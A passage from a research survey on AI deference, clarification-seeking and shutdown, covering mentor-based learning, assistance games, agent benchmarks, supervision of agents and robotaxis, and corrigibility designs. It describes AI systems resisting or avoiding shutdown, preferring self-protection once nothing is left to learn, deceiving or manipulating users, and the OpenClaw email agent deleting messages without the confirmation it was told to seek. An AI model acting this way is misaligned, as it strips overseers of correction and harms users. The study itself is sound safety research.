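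With β close enough to 1, this agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. For any such event, past observations can't rule out a model that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward from then on. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include that model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. As with Mentee, the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and deferral becomes rare, but neither paper gives a limit on the number of questions in a run of a given length. The exact calculations are also intractable except for very simple sets of models.

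*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a limit on how many times an agent defers to its mentor, for an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about a world with finitely many states. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing an optimal action. The agent can then approach optimal performance, even if the mentor performs poorly. The limit on deferrals grows as the fourth root of how far ahead the agent plans, so planning 16 times further ahead doubles it.

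### What happens when the mentor is late, absent or wrong

All of these results rely on the availability premise, since the mentor responds within the same step whenever the agent turns to her. But some depend on her promptness more than others.

During a random check, the agent in the 2025 algorithm asks without deferring. It acts on its own choice and uses the answer only to adjust its weights. A late answer would slow its learning, which the proof doesn't allow for, but the agent would still have a safe action. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent needs the answer before it acts. Without one it has to guess, and the limit on how bad a mistake can be no longer holds.

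The danger of the mentor's absence depends on how much the agent has already learned. Suppose again that situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and L is 1. The mentor, who never causes a catastrophe, is away for 100 steps, and the agent copies her answer from the nearest earlier situation. If it has ten evenly spaced answers, the nearest is 0.025 away on average, and the risk of catastrophe during her absence can be as high as 92%. With 1,000 answers, the risk is at most 2.5%. The agent starts with no answers, so it always needs one at the first step. A low average rate of questions therefore doesn't mean the mentor can be away early on or when the agent meets unfamiliar situations.

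Mentee is less affected by missing answers. If the mentor is available with the same fixed probability in every situation, the argument for Mentee's long-run performance still seems to hold, because Mentee learns from her more slowly but still learns. The pessimistic agent can also act without her when it defers only because she might get more reward. But when every option has a worst-case value of zero, the agent has no acceptable action of its own, and its safety guarantee depends on the mentor choosing for it.

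The theorems in both papers by Plaut and colleagues still hold when the mentor's answers are consistently bad, because they compare the agent's performance with hers. But the agent inherits her faults. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

Occasional mistakes by Alice break the proofs, which assume that one policy explains all her answers. If she is distracted and tells Rob to book a hotel next to a building site, Rob stores this as a precedent. Similar hotels then pass the test as familiar, so Rob can book one without asking. Kosoy's agent is even more vulnerable. All its hypotheses assume that the mentor never enters a trap, so if she enters one even once, the agent rejects every hypothesis in which that action leads to a trap, including the true one.

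### Waiting for the mentor

In a simple extension of the 2025 result, an agent that can safely do nothing could wait for a late answer. Suppose n = 1, the run lasts a million steps, the agent asks about 1,000 questions on unfamiliar situations, and the mentor has only a 10% chance of answering at each step. The agent then waits about ten steps per question, or 10,000 steps in total, which is 1% of the run. Leaving constants aside, this adds less to regret than the roughly 31,600 that the bound already allows.

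Waiting for the mentor works only if the situation stays the same in the meantime and the mentor eventually answers. Waiting must also be safe in unfamiliar situations, where the agent knows least. A car, for example, can't safely stop in the middle of a motorway. For the pessimistic agent, the worst case of waiting may be zero, as with any other action, so designers would have to tell it that waiting is safe. Waiting also doesn't help with wrong answers, because the agent doesn't know they are wrong.

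Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study what an agent can achieve when it has no mentor but can safely abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The agent has a policy that works in familiar conditions, and similar situations have similar rewards. It acts only within a trusted region around those conditions, and stops acting in any part of the region where acting has proved harmful. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, T, or about 13.8 for a million steps.

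If situations come from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret approaches zero, but the agent must risk large losses to learn. With L = 1 and a million steps, a single action inside the region can lose nearly 14 times the maximum gain from an action. Outside the region, the agent always abstains and learns nothing from doing so. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far enough from familiar conditions, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret. A safe waiting action can thus protect an agent while the mentor is away, but it can't provide the information the mentor would have given.

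Designers can also collect answers in advance, while the mentor is available. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of data could spare the agent from having to ask about every kind of situation. Cohen and Hutter note that a period in which the mentor chooses every action would strengthen their guarantee. That guarantee limits the probability that the agent causes a given unprecedented event to (1 - β)/(c × w). Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model of the world, and c is the probability of the model that predicts disaster after the event, relative to that of the true model. With β = 0.999999, c = 0.01 and w = 0.001, the limit is 10%. If the mentor's period of control raises w to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.02%.

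## Do present AI agents ask when they should, and do people answer in time?

Most current AI agents are language models connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. The theorems about deference don't apply to them directly, because nobody built them to maximise expected utility over an explicit belief about what the user wants. Developers train a model to predict text, then reward it for replies that people rate highly or for completing tasks. Such an agent has no stored estimate of U from which to calculate Δ, so whether it asks depends on its training and instructions.

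Training a model to produce highly rated single replies may discourage it from asking questions. *AssistanceZero* points out that such a model has little reason to ask for clarification, since a question helps only later in the conversation. The theorems can still serve as a standard for when an agent should ask, but only experiments can show whether present agents meet it.

### An assistant trained on an assistance game

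The assistant in *AssistanceZero* is an exception, because its developers trained it by approximately solving an assistance game. A person and the assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person can see the plan. The building area has 1,100 positions, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake.

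PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, failed at this. Most of the assistant's early moves were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In the new method, a neural network estimates what the person is building and what she will do next, and a separate search through possible moves uses these estimates to choose the assistant's action. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, but warned that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building.

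The assistant needs a simulated person to practise with, and the researchers compared eight. Two only maximised the reward and finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants that had practised with these two did worst. The best assistants had practised with simulated people that combined planning with imitation of real players, one of which finished 44% in five minutes. The imitation data consisted of only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

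With this simulated person, the new assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's own building moves from 245 to 179. Another assistant, which imitated an expert human assistant, built about 3% and cut only four moves. In a study with 16 real people, participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer moves with the new assistant than when they built alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections, such as by removing similar misplaced blocks after someone broke one.

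These results suggest that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but the experiments didn't test what happens when the human is unavailable. Participants were present for the whole session, the assistant learned by watching them rather than by waiting for replies, and one more move could undo any mistake.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

To test whether language-model agents ask when they should, researchers usually remove information from a task. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten reports of 500 software problems so that important details were missing. The models rarely asked anything unless instructed to. When they were required to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full reports. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good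 at judging whether a report was incomplete, with accuracies of 89% and 84%.

An agent may also discover a gap only after it has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with three to five such gaps each. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database without a definition of "quick". The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

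| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent can ask | Software tasks, all information given | Software tasks, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If its chance of resolving each gap were independent of the others, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task in 14% of attempts. It would succeed at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual result. Nearly half of its questions on database tasks, and almost three quarters on software tasks, didn't address any gap. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward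 for finding gaps without wasting questions, and both its questions and its success rate improved.

Newer models do much better when their instructions tell them to clarify the task first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them without contact with the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% with the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, completing 67%.

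Agents still often fail to ask on their own initiative. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, users left out requirements most often when they wanted information. In runs where users wanted information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 12%, and every other model 5% or less. Of all the questions agents asked, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. Phone agents in *iPrefBench* (2026) worded their questions well but often failed to recognise that they needed to ask.

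A high success rate can hide an agent's failure to ask. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents had to work out which item on a website a user meant. Reviewers examined 23 successful runs by one model, Terra, and found that in 20 of them it had guessed correctly while at least two different items still fitted the request.

### Asking less when it is time to act

An agent may also judge correctly that it should ask and then not ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios. In one, the agent was asked to clean up a downloads folder and could either move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. The models first judged a proposed action. For 48 of the scenarios, they then had to carry out the task with simulated tools.

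All ten models consulted the user less often when they acted than when they made judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. But the two settings differed in several ways, so Pochampally can't tell which difference caused the drop. When the models acted, they had to think of the action themselves, and nothing in the task mentioned permission.

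The models were rightly more cautious when an action was irreversible. They chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often, depending on the model, though some of the scenario pairs also differed in other ways. When a written policy specified when to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested followed it with at least 97% accuracy, but they had difficulty deciding for themselves how much the user had authorised.

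### Test users who always answer

In these tests, a program answers the agent's questions, usually by calling another language model, as in Overman and Bayati's tool-use experiment. The table below shows how four of the tests do this.

| Test by | Who answers | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | GPT-4o, which has the full problem report | Details from the report, or a statement that the information isn't there |
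| Trinh and colleagues | A Llama model that matches questions to a list of gaps | The stored correct answer, or "irrelevant question" |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements | A reply that a supervising model has checked and approved |
| Pochampally | A fixed message | "Yes, go ahead with that action." |

These users are never busy, asleep or annoyed by questions. ST-WebAgentBench, a 2024 test of web agents, also confirms actions automatically. *AM-Bench* (2026) assumes an available human even more directly. To estimate how useful a question would have been, it replaces the score of any run in which the agent asked with the same agent's average score under full instructions, even if nobody answered or the run timed out. In the terms of the hotel example, this sets the response probability r to 100%.

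Reliable answers make it easier to compare agents, and they suit tests of whether an agent notices a gap. But they can overstate how much asking would help with real users. Even a reliable answer doesn't always lead to action. In Pochampally's study, a fixed "yes" did so after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of the questions about timing, which "yes" doesn't answer.

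*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias", the tendency of simulated users to be too cooperative. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), less cooperative users substantially lowered agents' success rates, even though the users still provided all the information the task required.

Simulated users can also be wrong. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of their answers contradicted the task. Runs with such an answer averaged 0.14, against 0.29 for the others, although part of this gap may arise because agents ask more on harder tasks. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. Four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original request, the agent had asked nothing and succeeded. Good's theorem rules out an expected loss from free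 information only for an agent that interprets the answer correctly. Here, the agent could have noticed that the answer didn't fit the website.

An agent can avoid some bad answers by considering what the user is likely to know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to choose questions that were relevant and answerable. The model matched GPT-5's success rate on incomplete software tasks while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1.

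### Late answers and absent users

The hotel example assumed that a booking lost 5% of its value per hour. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly answers lose value during long tasks. Clarifying the goal early gave agents a 78% chance of succeeding in at least one of three attempts, but nearly all of the benefit was gone after 10% of the work. Clarifying the input data helped until about halfway through. After that, asking for any clarification led to worse results than never asking.

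A person who replies within minutes may therefore be too slow for an agent that keeps working. If a task takes 20 minutes, an answer about its goal has to arrive within about two minutes. An agent that stops to wait can still benefit fully from the answer, but it finishes later. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by having agents ask everything before they start, partly because clients may not be available throughout a long project. This suits many projects, because 69% of the requirements that real clients added after their initial request came in the first quarter of the conversation. They leave different patterns of client availability to future work.

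*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an absent user. Its scenarios run for seven to ten simulated days with a clock, and requests for approval get no decision while the user is asleep or otherwise unavailable. In one example, an agent prepares a new flight booking overnight and books it after getting approval in the morning. Claude Opus 5 correctly put urgent work first and postponed competing work in 52% of cases, while every other model scored below 20%. The agents also had to judge whether the user wanted them to prepare something, suggest it or do it. They matched the user's wishes in 39 to 52% of cases. The main experiments ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, but substantial gaps remained when the researchers switched it on for GPT-5.6 Sol.

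Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge written scenarios. They accepted correct help in only 27% of responses when it competed with the user's current work, but accepted help in 98% of responses when it was done overnight and needed correcting in the morning. Agents lost trust when they acted without the approval the user wanted, even if the result was right. On a five-point scale, trust fell by 1.86 points on average after such a lapse and rose by only 1.27 when the agent behaved properly again.

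### How people supervise agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched on automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, though they may also have set harder tasks. Watching is easy when a turn is short, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile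 of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Few people are likely to watch closely for that long.

Unlike many agents in the benchmarks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains its models to ask about ambiguous tasks, but acknowledges that they may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. In a wider sample that covered agents other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

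Approval rates are harder to interpret. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approved 93% of permission requests. They may have approved without reading, but even an ideal Alice would approve 90% of the bookings in case B. The software developer Willison argues that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

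Claude Code's settings roughly correspond to the three defaults on silence. With the standard setting, each action waits until the user approves it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. With approval switched off, every action goes ahead. In "auto mode", a separate classifier checks each action for signs of danger, so another program makes the decision rather than the agent. Users choose a setting in advance, whereas a timeout would change the rule after a period without an answer.

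An agent can keep working while it waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves the proposed action while the agent continues with other tasks. When the answer arrives, the system resumes the action from the same point. The user keeps a veto, but the saved action may no longer be appropriate if circumstances have changed. The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* also allows questions to stay pending until a shared, intermittently available person can answer, and withdraws a question if the agent finds the answer first.

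Review can also become the bottleneck after an agent has finished. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes this problem in a long-term study of a company with a "2x mandate". If finished work has to wait for a reviewer, making the agent faster only lengthens the queue.

### Robotaxis waiting for confirmation

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what to do. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the delays added to the congestion.

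The earlier queueing example assumed that assistants send requests at independent, random times. A power cut makes many cars send requests at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can answer 12 requests a minute and 300 cars send requests within ten minutes. After those ten minutes, 180 cars are still waiting, and the last one waits another 15 minutes. The same staff could easily handle 300 requests spread over an hour.

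A car that stops until help arrives can block others, though stopping may be a safe default for one car on a quiet street. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff may have needed to move certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car without a connection can't get an answer however many staff are on duty.

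Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. Waymo still planned to change the software so that its cars would handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo could shorten the queue by adding staff or by having its cars request confirmation less often, but the second option is safe only if the cars' higher confidence is justified.

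### An email agent that didn't stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting emails without asking. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. A screenshot shows her asking the agent what it was doing while it ran commands to remove old messages in bulk.

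According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long conversation to save space. The details come from her own account and screenshots. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reports that the agent acknowledged breaking the instruction after she had ended its processes on the computer.

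Yue was available, knew what she wanted and objected while the agent was still working. In the off-switch game, that would have been enough to prevent any loss, because an action the person stops always has a payoff of 0. But her messages were just more text for the agent to interpret, so they were only advice, and she had to reach another machine to stop it. If an agent deletes two emails a second and its owner needs two minutes to reach that machine, it deletes another 240 emails before she can stop it.

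## Can deference be made independent of how good and available the human is?

An assistant that defers only when it expects the person's answer to help will stop deferring once it thinks she is unreliable, slow or absent. It bases that judgement on the same beliefs that the off switch is there to correct. Some researchers therefore want an assistant that stops on command, whatever it thinks of the person or the command.

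### A switch that a faulty assistant ignores

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an assistant chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 - 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or -50. In 10% of cases, a programmer gets a sign wrong, and the assistant believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The assistant does not know that this error is possible.

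Left to itself, a working assistant expects -24 from the risky action and picks the safe one. A faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. If she then tells it to shut down, which is worth 0, it carries on for the same reason. Her commands can teach it about θ, but no value of θ makes stopping look better. Suppose she always orders the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the assistant takes the risky one anyway. The average payoff is

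0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 - 0.05 × 50 = -1.5

Carey shows that no other way of giving orders brings it above zero. But if the designers hard-code the assistant to shut down on command, the same orders yield 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The hard-coded rule fails if the assistant can avoid the situations in which the shutdown command works, because a faulty assistant will then avoid them and the average payoff is negative again. Carey tries two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes working assistants shut down too, so nobody gains anything. The second gives the assistant, on shutdown, exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. The assistant then doesn't avoid those situations if doing so is slightly worse for it, but does if that brings a slight benefit, for instance because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

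Testing the assistant's model of the person first, as Milli and colleagues propose, doesn't catch every such error. In Carey's example, an assistant treats two different actions as one and always performs the worse of them. Its predictions of the person's orders look perfect, so it passes the test. If the better action is shutting down, it will never shut down. Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that has verifiable code and works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The assistant should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it.

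### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the problem goes well beyond programming mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

In the blog's example, an AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, but they want none of these. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips. According to the off-switch game, it should now let the programmer stop it, because people will pursue their own goals better than it can by guessing. But it can also stay on, find out which of its two remaining theories fits better, and act on that one. Once it has learned everything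 it expects to learn, it gains nothing from allowing a veto, just as Rob gains nothing by deferring once it is certain about the hotel. Because the AI can predict this, it has a reason to protect itself from the start.

Russell replies that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. With a broad enough prior, the evidence leads it towards what people want. Listening less is then harmless, because it already does what they would have told it to. Russell adds that the learned goal need not be exactly right, since one that gives people 99.9% of what the right goal would is probably still far better than what they could manage on their own.

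Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects that any rule people can write today for learning human values would settle on something far from those values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence can correct.

Carey's faulty assistant has such a model. It has the right prior over θ and updates it properly, but the true payoff isn't among the possibilities it considers. Russell's near-miss argument is a good reason to think that some wrong models would do little harm, but it doesn't give people a way to correct the ones that do a lot of harm.

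### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the assistant five objectives in order of priority: wait for the person's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects, and do the task well. Each has a score and a weight, and the gaps between the weights are so large that success at the task can't make up for a failure on any objective above it.

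In case B, where a booking is worth between -10 and 90, weights of 500, 400, 300, 200 and 1 satisfy the most lenient version of Nayebi's conditions. Rob gains 500 by waiting and loses 500 by booking at once or switching itself off. This difference of 1,000 far outweighs the value of the booking, so Rob waits for Alice whether she errs 2% of the time or decides by tossing a coin.

Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy for such an assistant is always to wait, leave the switch alone and say only true things. The proof holds for people who make mistakes and for any division of knowledge between the two players. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, the assistant would therefore wait even when it had legacy code. If it couldn't tell the person which code it had, the expected payoff would be 1 instead of 7/4.

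Developers would have to train models to estimate the five scores, and these models would make errors. For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure by a constant times the total error, in which errors in the learned objectives count four times. With the weights above, the constant is about 0.1. An error of 0.01 in the deference score alone shifts the weighted total by 5, so the bound is about 200%, which guarantees nothing. Raising the weights for deference, truthfulness and side effects to 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500 lowers the bound to 28%. Over many rounds, the bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount rate of 0.99 per round, this factor is about 170 for 100 rounds and 2.3 million for 1,000.

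Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible and still leave the person worse off, or benefit her without being corrigible. To show that this design benefits the person, Nayebi has to assume that the person stops the assistant whenever stopping is the better choice given what she knows, and that stopping is harmless on average. So the value of the result still depends on the person, even though the assistant's waiting no longer does.

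The truthfulness score also has a gap. It rules out lies but not omissions, because giving no account scores the same as giving a full one.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Orseau and Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility in 2016 for agents that learn from rewards. If a person often stops such an agent in a certain place, it may learn to avoid that place. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the key idea of safe interruptibility as treating interventions as internal to the agent rather than as something its environment does to it.

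Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on how it updates its estimates. Suppose a robot earns 10 by going through a doorway, but half the time someone there turns it back and it earns nothing. Another route, uninterrupted, earns 7. SARSA, a standard learning method, values the doorway by what the robot actually did there, which averages 5, so the robot switches to the other route. Q-learning, another standard method, values the doorway by the best action available there, which is still worth 10, so the robot keeps coming back and the person can keep stopping it. SARSA behaves like Q-learning here if it updates using the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

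Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a modified SARSA can be. Their results don't require the human to be right, or the agent to believe that she is. She does need to be able to override the agent, but she can't do so every time, or it would never learn what happens when it isn't interrupted.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) classes this method as a variant of utility indifference, the compensation scheme that Carey had tested. An indifferent agent has no incentive to influence the command, but it also has no incentive to maintain a shutdown mechanism that has no other use, to make sure the person is well informed, or to avoid building other agents that ignore her. A later version, causal indifference, makes the agent plan both for the command coming and for it not coming, while disregarding its own influence on which happens. Such an agent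 prepares to obey and avoids building agents that disobey, but it still has no incentive to inform the person properly.

### No preference about when to stop

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means giving up something they value. One way to avoid this result is to drop the condition that the agent can rank any two outcomes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length. Such an agent may prefer five paperclips to four if both lives end after two steps. But it has no preference between a one-step life and a two-step life, however many paperclips each contains, and chooses between them at random.

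In practice, an agent rarely knows how long it will run, so it chooses between gambles. In Thornley's example, people want to shut down an agent that cares only about paperclips. It can allow this or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes after one step | Paperclips if shutdown comes after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) |
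| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing yields 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column and allows the shutdown, because allowing is better in both. Thornley proves that an agent of this kind never resists when some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every possible length of life and better for at least one.

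Thornley expects this to be true in almost all situations, since resistance uses up time and energy, but describes two exceptions. First, an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Putting several buttons in different places would reduce this risk. Second, an agent might treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If it expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 after resisting and surviving, neither option is better in both columns. Thornley's fuller rule for such cases adds up the columns and ignores how likely each length is. Resisting then scores 10 and allowing scores 4, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only weakly and almost certainly fail.

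Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The agents collected coins on small grids, where a button delayed shutdown. The reward for a coin shrank if the agent had often chosen the same shutdown time before, and the agent couldn't see or remember its earlier choices. It therefore learned to choose a shutdown time at random and then collect what it could. On new grids, two kinds of learning agent scored about 0.75 out of 1 on both usefulness and neutrality about shutdown time. A language model answering multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

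But this measure scores usefulness relative to the length the agent has chosen. In one of the grids, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the time it has, or press the button and reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the loss grows without limit as the rewards of a longer life increase, and considers this a large sacrifice for safety. Thornley would reply that deployed agents choose between gambles, and that the fuller rule still lets them invest. An agent that can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next step takes the $3, even though it might be shut down first.

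Thornley's design requires very little of the person. Even if she is wrong about everything, the agent will still let her press the shutdown button. But the design covers only shutdown. The agent has no reason to propose its plans to her or follow any other order, and it will lie to her if lying yields more paperclips no matter when it is shut down.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt work in the other direction. They ask what has to be true of an agent and a person together for the off switch to protect the person, and arrive at three conditions:

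- **Obedience.** If she asks the agent to shut down, it does, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** She asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can see, carrying on has a lower expected utility than stopping. She may also ask when it isn't necessary.
- **Caution.** Shutting down never leaves her worse off on average than a neutral level of zero. This prevents the agent from making itself indispensable.

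An agent that meets all three conditions is called "shutdown instructable", and it provably never does harm on average. When stopping is better, the vigilant person asks the agent to stop and the obedient agent does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore no worse than stopping every time, which is worth at least zero by the caution condition.

This is a low bar. If Alice vetoes every bad booking in case B and half the good ones, deferring to her is worth 20.25, which satisfies the theorem even though Rob could get 40 alone. Alice can also be vigilant without knowing about the building site, as long as bookings that look like this one are good on average. But Carey and Everitt show that after a single failure of vigilance or obedience, under some possible preferences the person loses out because she couldn't control the agent.

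Keeping the person vigilant is partly the agent's job, since an agent that distracts or deceives them fails to do so. Carey and Everitt suggest an algorithm that pursues the task subject to the three conditions, but they note that to check vigilance and caution exactly, the agent would need to know the person's true utility function, in which case it would hardly need instructions.

They also acknowledge that constant supervision may be impractical, and define an alternative called shutdown alignment. A shutdown-aligned agent stops whenever a vigilant user would have told it to, whether or not its user actually does. This suits an absent user, but only if the agent already knows what she would want. It also gives her less control. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It counts as aligned because it stops at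 the right times, but if the user came to care simply about being obeyed, it would still do the opposite of what she said.

### Four people, four designs

The table compares how the designs cope with a person who falls short in each of four ways.

| Design | She errs | She is slow | She is absent | She is misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives (Nayebi) | Waits and follows the wrong answer | Waits, whatever the delay costs | Keeps waiting; the model has no rule for silence | Doesn't lie to her, but follows an answer based on others' lies |
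| Safe interruptibility | Doesn't learn to avoid her | Carries on until she steps in | Carries on | Accepts the interruption, whatever prompted it |
| Same-length preferences (Thornley) | Allows a mistaken shutdown | Carries on until she presses the button | Carries on with whatever goal it has | Won't pay to deceive her about shutdown, but may deceive her for other gains |
| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | Guarantee survives needless stops but not missed ones | Guarantee fails if harm comes before her command | Guarantee holds only if the agent stays off | Guarantee fails if she misses a reason to stop |

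All four remove or restrict the assistant's own judgement of whether the human is worth obeying, but none of them supplies a command that she doesn't give. In Carey's game with the sign error, the hard-coded switch is useless if she is absent, and the average payoff drops from 0.9 back to -1.5. Switching the assistant on is worthwhile only if she is there to give the shutdown order more than 62.5% of the time. A rule to obey therefore needs a second rule for what to do when she gives no order, and the possible defaults have the same drawbacks here as they do for an assistant that calculates Δ.

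The next table extends cases A and B to show the loss from unconditional waiting in the hotel example. Rob always waits, and drops the booking if no answer comes. In both columns Rob believes case B. In the first column that belief is right. In the second, the evidence supports case A, but a design fault has made Rob overconfident.

| Alice | Value if Rob's belief is right | Value if the evidence supports case A |
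|---|---|---|
| Errs 5% of the time | 38.5 | 16.7 |
| Takes ten hours, at a loss of 5% an hour | 24.2 | 10.8 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 |
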